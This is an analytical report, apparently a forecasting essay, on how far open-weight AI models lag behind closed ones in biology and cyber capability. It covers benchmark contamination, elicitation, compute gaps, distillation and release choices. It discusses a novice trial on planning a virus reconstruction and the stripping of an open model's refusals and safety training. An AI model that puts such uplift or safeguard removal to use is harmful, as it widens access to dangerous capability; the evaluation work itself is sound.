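A test can also stop being useful as a warning well before any model scores 100%. All 13 open-weight models beat the human reference on HPCT, and the lowest score was 48.3%. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored the human experts on all its written tests. Once every model beats the experts, beating them no longer helps identify which models could help a novice cause harm, and developers struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

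### When did closed models cross the threshold?

In 2025 two developers applied their stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the models needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under the safeguards it calls ASL-3, saying it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High from its release on 17 July, though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

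These are sensible ways to run a safety policy, but they give poor starting dates for measuring a lag, because the models may have crossed the threshold earlier, later or not at all.

The table shows how much the choice matters. For illustration, the third column treats Kimi K3 as the first open-weight model to cross the same threshold, on 27 July 2026, when its weights were due out. The last column gives a forecast of when an open-weight model would cross it, assuming a six-month lag.

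| Event taken as the crossing | Date | Lag if Kimi K3 caught up | Forecast from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't rule out the threshold for Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 months | November 2025 |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High | 17 July 2025 | 12 months | January 2026 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which outscores experts on SecureBio's written tests | 23 April 2026 | 3 months | October 2026 |

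The end point of the lag is just as unclear. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds little to the danger from comparable open-weight models. Beam could receive that rating even if all of those models had crossed OpenAI's High threshold. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) came closer to an absolute judgement. In July 2025 it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biology and chemistry, the middle of three risk levels. That was two months after Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, but the two months don't measure the lag because the yellow zone and Anthropic's threshold are different standards.

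A forecaster should use the same standard for both ends of the lag. If the lag starts when a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability in a closed model, it should end when a similar assessment can't rule it out in an open-weight one. In the gpt-oss study, the retrained model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. This suggests that gpt-oss had not crossed the threshold by August 2025, two and a half months after Opus 4 came out, which gives a minimum for the lag. That minimum is tentative, because OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds differently and other open-weight models might have done better with the same retraining.

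For someone deciding when to have defences ready, the earliest plausible starting date is the safer choice, because being ready too soon usually does less harm than being ready too late.

### Written answers and laboratory work

A high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory, because laboratory work also takes manual skill, equipment, materials and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers have often not established that written or computer-based scores predict laboratory results. Models may also have seen similar questions in training, and simple statistical patterns are enough to solve some tests based on genetic sequences.

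The link can be weak even between different computer-based tests. In Reflection AI's results, Beam scored highest of the 13 models on HPCT but came eleventh on both DNA design tasks that Reflection AI took from ABC-Bench, where models have to use software to complete a piece of work.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 and the Beam users 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

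These models outscore experts on written questions, yet they were of little use to most of the novices. The trial was too small to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material help. With two non-zero scores in ten, the true share of Kimi K3 users who would make some progress could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The trial also lacked a group working without a model and a group using a closed model, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

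Weak evidence about laboratory ability affects estimates of when models become dangerous more than estimates of the lag. If written tests overstate the practical ability of open and closed models equally, the measured lag could still be about right, but both would become dangerous later than their scores suggest. The measured lag would be wrong if one group of developers had trained more heavily for written tests. For example, if open-weight models had seen more of the questions, they would be further behind in the laboratory than on the tests.

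### Borrowing a lag from cyber

A forecaster who needs a number for biology can start from the cyber lag, which is better measured, provided they widen the range. AISI estimates the cyber lag at four to seven months, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months falls within that range. The geometric mean of AISI's endpoints is √(4 × 7), or about 5.3 months, and each endpoint differs from it by a factor of about 1.3.

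The next step is to allow for differences between fields. A factor of two in either direction seems reasonable. Lags on private benchmarks are about twice those on public ones, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber but six months behind overall. If the two sources of error are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.1.

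Dividing and multiplying 5.3 months by 2.1 gives a range of about 2.5 to 11 months. The factor of two is a judgement, and with a factor of three the range would run from less than two months to more than 16.

The SecureBio comparisons give some support for the wider spread, because the lag was at most three months on MBCT and possibly more than ten on WCB. They don't show whether biology lags are typically longer or shorter than cyber lags, so there is no good reason to move the middle of the range. The same range could be used for chemistry, but there is no measured chemistry lag to check it against.

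This range covers only the time open-weight models take to reach similar test scores. The starting dates in the table above are 11 months apart, so the choice of starting date adds at least as much uncertainty to a biology forecast as the lag does.

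## Correcting a measured lag for known biases

Errors in testing can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier or further behind it than they are. Epoch AI says its average estimate of a four-month lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Testers overstate the lag mostly by putting little effort into getting the best out of an open-weight model.

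Which corrections apply depends on what the forecaster wants to know, such as when anyone will be able to download an equally capable model or when someone will be able to run one on a home computer.

### Public benchmarks

GLM-5.2 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions are public, but is far behind on PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs in another language. The last two columns convert CAISI's scores into odds.

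| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The obvious explanation is contamination, meaning the training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. A developer can also optimise for a well-known test without training on its questions, by keeping whichever training changes raise the score. Either way, the score rises by more than the model's general ability. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and describes it as uncontaminated.

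Part of the contrast is due to the ceiling on GPQA, though, since two models that both score over 90% can't be 36 points apart. In odds, GPT-5.5 leads by a factor of two on GPQA and five on PortBench, which is still a clear difference but a much smaller one than 4 points against 36. The GPQA gap could also be due to chance.

The two tests also measure different things. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, while PortBench requires a model to work on a program for a long time using tools. SWE-Bench Verified is a better comparison with PortBench because it also tests models as programming agents, but its problems are public. GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, so the kind of task doesn't fully explain the gap on PortBench.

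Claude Opus 4.8 also did much worse on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench. Measured in odds, its drop was as large as GLM-5.2's, so GLM-5.2 trails it equally on both tests. Either contamination raised Opus 4.8's SWE-Bench score just as much, or PortBench depends on something that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at. The contrast between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is therefore consistent with contamination but doesn't show how large the effect is.

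Closed developers have to deal with contamination too. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview describes how the company tried to limit the effect of test questions in its training data, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But it calls the idea that Chinese developers are only overfitting to benchmarks "incredibly naive and incorrect".

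Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, shows a similar pattern in hacking. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program using a flaw described in the prompt. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the test is essentially saturated. Frontier models can crash the program over 95% of the time, but the prompt doesn't make clear that only crashes caused by the described flaw count. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym may therefore be weak evidence of its hacking ability.

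The best estimate of this bias comes from the WeirdML researchers' 17 benchmarks. At the middle of each range, open models lagged by nine months on the private tests and five on the public ones, a factor of 1.8. This factor is probably too high, because the known leaks in the private tests favour closed models. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath questions, and developers could have seen some ARC-AGI tasks that testers sent to their APIs. The factor is also too large for the ECI, which already includes several private tests.

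To check for this bias, a tester can compare a model's scores on public and private tests of the same skill, preferably against those of several closed models. A test written after the model came out is even better.

### When the clock starts and stops

Closed developers often use a model themselves for weeks or months before customers get it. According to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it planned to hold that model back for months.

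The dates for Mythos Preview are better documented. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Selected organisations got access to a stronger version on 7 April. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Anthropic may have had that level of hacking ability for 58 days before the general public did.

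The table shows how long open-weight models took to reach GPT-5.5's level at hacking, depending on the start and end dates used. It assumes that the early version Epoch AI describes is the one Anthropic's staff first used. It also treats Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level, because K3.1 Pro matched the stronger Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, while GLM-5.3 scored two points below GPT-5.5 on the Cyber ECI.

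| Clock starts | Date in 2026 | Until Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro (October) | Until Moonshot published the weights (4 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 February | About 8 months | 8.3 months |
| Limited access to Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 6.5 months | 6.9 months |
| General release of GPT-5.5 | 23 April | About 6 months | 6.4 months |

The choice of start date changes the lag by almost two months. Internal use is the right start date for measuring how far ahead closed developers are. For preparation time, the lag should be measured from when defenders can use the model, which for most of them means general release. Even that date can be unclear. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos.

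The choice of end date usually matters less. For Kimi K3 it would change the lag by 11 days, based on the dates that UK AISI and CAISI give. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to delay the public release by about two weeks for more security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. For misuse, the lag should end when the weights become public, because the developer controls access until then.

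A forecaster should measure the lag and make the forecast from the same kind of start date. If the lag was measured from general release, adding it to the date of a model's first internal use makes the forecast too early. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the error would be nearly two months.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, a larger token budget or further training. AISI did no special elicitation for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro and says its tests probably underestimate them slightly. Underestimating open-weight models makes the measured lag longer than the real one.

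Even a simple prompt can affect scores. When CAISI tested models on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.AI to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 97% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98%, so the prompt's effect was several times larger than the one-point gap between the two models.

Further training can do much more, as OpenAI found when it retrained gpt-oss on biology. GLM-5.3 gives a sense of the effect in hacking, where it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model works on tasks.

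In principle, someone with GLM-5.2's weights could have done some of this training. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. If an outsider had managed the same improvement immediately, that level of hacking ability would have been available about two months earlier. Few outsiders have the skill and computing power for this, so the usual correction should be smaller than two months. The most direct check is to retrain the open-weight model and test it again. Ideally, testers would put the same effort into the closed model, but they rarely have the access to do so.

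A correction to a score also has to be converted into months. Under the slope rule, with Epoch AI's figure of 14 ECI points a year, underestimating an open-weight model by one point adds about 26 days to its lag. Under a rule based on matching models, correcting that point may leave the lag unchanged, or may change it by several months if the extra point takes the open-weight model past a closed one.

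### Token budgets, compression and safeguards

Giving a model more tokens can raise its score as much as months of progress would, as the Lyptus study found for GPT-5.3-Codex. Unequal token budgets therefore bias the measured lag in favor of the model that gets more. thezvi notes that Kimi K3's published scores all use its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol do on similar tests. This makes K3's lag look shorter than it would with equal budgets.

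CAISI gives every model the same limit on weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, and each new token it reads counts as 0.23. Every input token, whether new or reread, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million new ones, and repeatedly rereading its own work brings its total input to 20 million. It would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the PortBench limit of one million.

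An equal token budget is fair in one sense, but a model that writes at greater length could run out before it finishes. Open-weight models are also usually cheaper per token, so comparing at equal cost would tend to shorten the measured lag. Testers can check whether the budget matters by raising it and seeing whether the open-weight model still matches the same closed model.

Testers must also choose which version of an open-weight model to run. Developers and hosting companies often compress models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but can lower scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 because Z.AI seemed to do the same for its own users. CAISI then reproduced Z.AI's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, which suggests that compression did little harm.

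That check could miss small losses, because GPQA scores have a standard error of about two points. A compressed model that was 1% less likely to complete each step of a 32-step attack would finish the attack 27% less often. Outside hosts also sometimes run a model slightly incorrectly, so testers should compare several hosts or run the model themselves.

Safeguards can bias the measured lag in either direction. A closed model's refusals make the lag look too short, as in the biology tests. CAISI therefore tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters switched off, although customers get these models with the filters on. It left every model's built-in refusals in place, but an attacker could remove those of an open-weight model, so any refusals by that model make the lag look too long. Such refusals hardly affected recent hacking tests, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused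 only occasionally and GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

### Models that people can run at home

Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people can run them on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 88 of them. Most people would have to rent servers, which costs money and gives the hosting company a chance to notice misuse.

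In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card then priced under $2,500, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, just below the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag on real work might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

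Epoch AI repeated this finding in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, but as of late October 2026 it listed no newer estimate among its work on open-weight models. Its May 2026 index allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, was released on 25 February and scored 144.9 on the ECI. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on the card. Closed models had reached the same score ten to eleven months earlier. The best open-weight model of any size was 6.6 months behind on 25 February, so the hardware limit added about four months. This assumes that the compressed model would perform as well as the hosted one.

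Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts a longer wait of roughly 18 months, until around the end of 2027, before a model as good as GLM-5.2 runs on one RTX 5090. Since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, consumer hardware would then be about two years behind GPT-5.2. This is one practitioner's forecast, but the lag on consumer hardware could well grow if the best open-weight models keep getting bigger.

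### Adjusting a four-month headline

| Source of error | Effect on the measured lag | Size | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination and optimising for public tests | Too short | Up to a factor of 1.8 | Use private or new tests of the same skill |
| Tests near their ceiling | Usually too short | Varies | Compare odds and add harder tests |
| Closed models not yet released | Too short | 6 to 8 weeks for Mythos Preview | Look for dates of first internal use |
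| Stopping at API launch | Too short | 11 days for Kimi K3, as planned | Use the date of the weights |
| Light elicitation of open-weight models | Too long | Up to about two months for GLM-5.2 | Retrain the model and test it again |
| Unequal token budgets | Either | Up to ten months in the Lyptus study | Rerun with a larger budget |
| Compressed weights or poor hosting | Too long | Small in CAISI's check | Reproduce the developer's scores |
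| Closed model's safeguards left on | Too short | Large if it often refuses | Count refusals and retest without filters |
| Open-weight model's refusals left on | Too long | Small in recent hacking tests | Remove the refusals and retest |
| Ignoring hardware limits | Too short for home users | About four months | Test models that fit on one card |

The following adjustment of Epoch AI's four-month average is only illustrative. It estimates the time from a closed model's first internal use until anyone can download an equally capable one.

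| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average for January to May 2026 | – | 4 months |
| Require the open-weight model to have the higher score | + 2 months | 6 months |
| Rely on private tests alone | × 9/7 | 7.7 months |
| Allow for better elicitation | − 1 month | 6.7 months |
| Count from first internal use | + 1.5 months | 8.2 months |

The two extra months are Epoch AI's figure for a stricter matching rule. The factor of 9/7 assumes that the index gives equal weight to public tests, with a five-month lag, and private tests, with a nine-month lag. The average lag would then be seven months, and using only private tests would multiply it by 9/7. The elicitation correction, half of the two months suggested by GLM-5.3, is a guess. The last step slightly rounds up the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its limited release. Other models may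 have had shorter or longer delays.

Without the last step, the lag counted from a closed model's release is 6.7 months. That is close to CAISI's estimates of six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both based partly on private tests. For models that run on home computers, the lag would be about four months longer.

Under different assumptions, the 8.2 months could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 12. It is lowest if we assume no bias from public tests and correct by a full two months for elicitation, and highest if we use the factor of 1.8 and make no elicitation correction. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about public tests, so running the newest open-weight models on private tests would narrow it the most.

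## What keeps the lag as long as it is

Adding a past lag to a future date assumes that the causes of the lag won't change. The main causes are each side's computing power, how much open-weight developers can learn from closed models, which models developers publish, and how fast the best closed models improve. In November 2026 alone, the US government changed its chip rules and Anthropic delayed training its next model, so a forecaster can't assume that any of these causes will stay the same.

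### Computing power

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and they have much less computing power, or compute, than the leading American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A developer with less compute trains smaller models, serves fewer customers, and runs fewer of the experiments that use most of an AI company's compute.

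For any fixed level of capability, though, this handicap wears off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level about sixfold each year. If the leader has G times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then

wait in years = log G ÷ log r.

Suppose a closed developer uses all its compute to reach some capability level today, and a rival has a tenth as much compute. If the compute needed to reach that level falls sixfold each year, the rival can do the training run after log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. This estimate changes a lot with the assumed compute gap and rate of decline.

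| Compute gap | Yearly fall in compute needed | Growth in the follower's compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times | None | 15 months |
| 20 times | 6 times | None | 20 months |
| 10 times | 6 times | 2.5 times a year | 10 months |
| 10 times | 60 times | None | 7 months |

The figure in the third row comes from Mantell and Stewart, who report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last row comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, which made the models easy to match later with less compute. The post and the objection could both be right. Open models will probably catch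 up sooner when the first closed model to reach a level relied on extra compute rather than efficient methods.

Most measured lags are well under 15 months, so compute can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, yet R1 came out four months after o1-preview. Reasoning training was a new method that gave a large efficiency gain to anyone who worked it out, and the sixfold average smooths out jumps like that.

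The compute in a single training run may not be the main obstacle either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that developers outside any monitoring agreement might already have enough compute to train comparable models. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

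Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 30% of that speed, the whole site would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. A large Chinese developer could therefore manage one such run if it had the site to itself, but it would be harder to also run all the experiments that show which run is worth doing.

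The chip gap is unlikely to close soon. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei, China's main chip designer, is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while its lead in computing speed per gigabyte grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

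Chinese developers therefore depend on foreign chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted renting as well. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The restrictions are in an interim final rule (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the details could still change.

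US policy could also shorten the lag by allowing more chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if three million of Nvidia's H200 chips were exported to China in 2026, they would provide more AI computing power than Chinese chipmakers could match before 2028 or 2029.

The clearest warning of a change in the lag would be a change in the ratio of compute spending between the leading closed and open-weight developers. In the simple formula, a ratio of 20 instead of 10 adds about five months. Large H200 sales would point to a shorter lag, and strict enforcement of the November rule to a longer one. Developers have already trained the next few models, and a large training run can take about three months, so a forecaster would probably see the change in chip supply well before seeing its effect in a published model.

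### Copying and distillation

Once a company shows that something works, open-weight developers know it is worth trying. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. Within seven months, a small academic team working from a high-level description had built a model that scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

But closed developers can copy too, and open-weight models are the easiest to copy from. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have built products on top of Chinese open models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas helps developers enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

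Distillation favours the follower more clearly. The follower asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains its own model (the student) on the answers, which saves some of the work of finding good answers by trial and error. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further.

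Distillation needs only modest amounts of data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using around four billion tokens. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's accusation is right and each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long.

How much compute distillation saves is hard to measure because it depends on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, which scored 84% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97%. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it scored 34%, compared with R1's 72%. Distillation transfers a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge, so a distilled model may look closer to the frontier on well-known benchmarks than it is.

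Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap "several times" over but doesn't close it. If "several" means three, the wait in the worked example falls from 15 months to eight, close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The inputs are rough, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The US government attributes more of open-weight models' progress to distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. American officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't itself illegal,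 although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors.

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told reporters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

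Epoch AI's estimate is too vague to show whether distillation is one factor among several or the main one. Distillation saves about five of the 15 months if it narrows the compute gap twofold, and about 11 if it narrows the gap fivefold.

Hacking offers some evidence that open-weight developers can do without distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on cyber exploits. That would make sense if closed models refuse to produce the answers a distilled model would need to learn from. But K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. Moonshot attributes the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reports that Z.AI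 also trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. These accounts come from the developers themselves, who have an obvious reason not to mention distillation.

Distillation can't begin until someone outside the company can use the model being copied. If closed developers start reserving their best models for vetted customers, any effect should appear first as a longer lag in matching those models than in matching models anyone can use through an API. A clearly longer lag for the restricted models would suggest that distillation matters a great deal and that the overall lag will grow as access tightens. If the two lags are about the same, blocking distillation probably won't delay open-weight models much.

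### Choosing what to publish

However capable a model is, it advances the open-weight frontier only if its developer releases the weights. Companies have changed their minds about releasing them, in both directions. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to release its next model closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". The Chinese company Baidu had been committed to closed models but switched to open ones after DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

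Recent leading open-weight models have reached the public quickly. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch, and Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner was not fully independent of Z.AI, since Concordia had worked with the company on its risk framework.

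The two-week delay adds little to the lag compared with the disagreement between indexes. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes their guardrails as permanent and Z.AI's as temporary. The delay may still have been more useful to defenders than its length suggests, because Z.AI launched the model alongside a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

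Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous ability before release by taking security-related data out of two stages of training while keeping the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its choice with the usual protections switched on.

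| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot launched K3 and K3.1 Pro 99 days apart. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points in that time. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth, which equals about 16 days of progress. Measured in odds, which is fairer when scores are near the ceiling, it cut the gain by a little over a quarter, or 27 days. The removal therefore set the model back roughly two to four weeks at Moonshot's pace.

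Even that may overstate the effect on the open-weight frontier, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the trimmed K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot. One developer's restraint can lower the frontier only to the level of the next-best open-weight model. Someone with the weights could also train some of the missing skill back in. The test is unpublished, so outsiders can't check any of these scores.

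Moonshot says it aims not to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability with its open weights, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot and its rivals all treated three months as a minimum, the lag on hacking could stop shrinking at about three months, even if they were technically able to reduce it further. So far, the evidence for such a minimum is one company's description of one model.

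If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Western developers could take over, but their current open-weight models are weaker. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. By Raschka's figures, the lag would be almost three months longer if Ergo were the best open-weight model left.

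Forecasters can watch licence terms and the time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, since any extra delay adds directly to the lag. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the model's licence imposes commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to it. Such terms may be a sign that a developer finds it too expensive to give its best work away, though they won't deter a criminal who has downloaded the weights. The strongest signal would be Moonshot, Z.AI or DeepSeek keeping a flagship model on its own servers, because the lag would then grow by a day every day unless another developer released comparable weights.

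### The pace of the closed frontier

Closed models have improved much faster since April 2024, with a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, that gain would normally take about four months, though Mantell and Stewart caution that Fable's score is only one data point. If closed developers are starting to use their own models to speed up research, those with the most compute can run the most AI researchers, and open models could take longer to reach new capability levels even if the chip gap stays the same.

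A slower frontier would tend to shorten the lag. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind and every closed developer stops for six weeks. If the open-weight developers are unaffected, they will reach the next level of capability on the same date as before, but only about two and a half months after the closed developers. Defenders will have less time between first seeing the capability in a closed model and facing it in a downloadable one. If the open-weight developers depend on distilling closed models, they will be delayed too, and the lag may hardly change.

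Anthropic's recent measures are a much weaker version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its competitors haven't stopped, and the frontier is the best score from any company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

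Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. This could have a larger effect on the measured lag, but the direction depends on the starting date. The lag would look shorter if measured from a model's general release, because that release would come later, but it could grow if measured from the model's first internal use, because outsiders couldn't distil the model before its release.

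One stronger proposal, from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), is for AI companies to disclose how they use their compute, have auditors check it, and limit the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Another stronger proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training.

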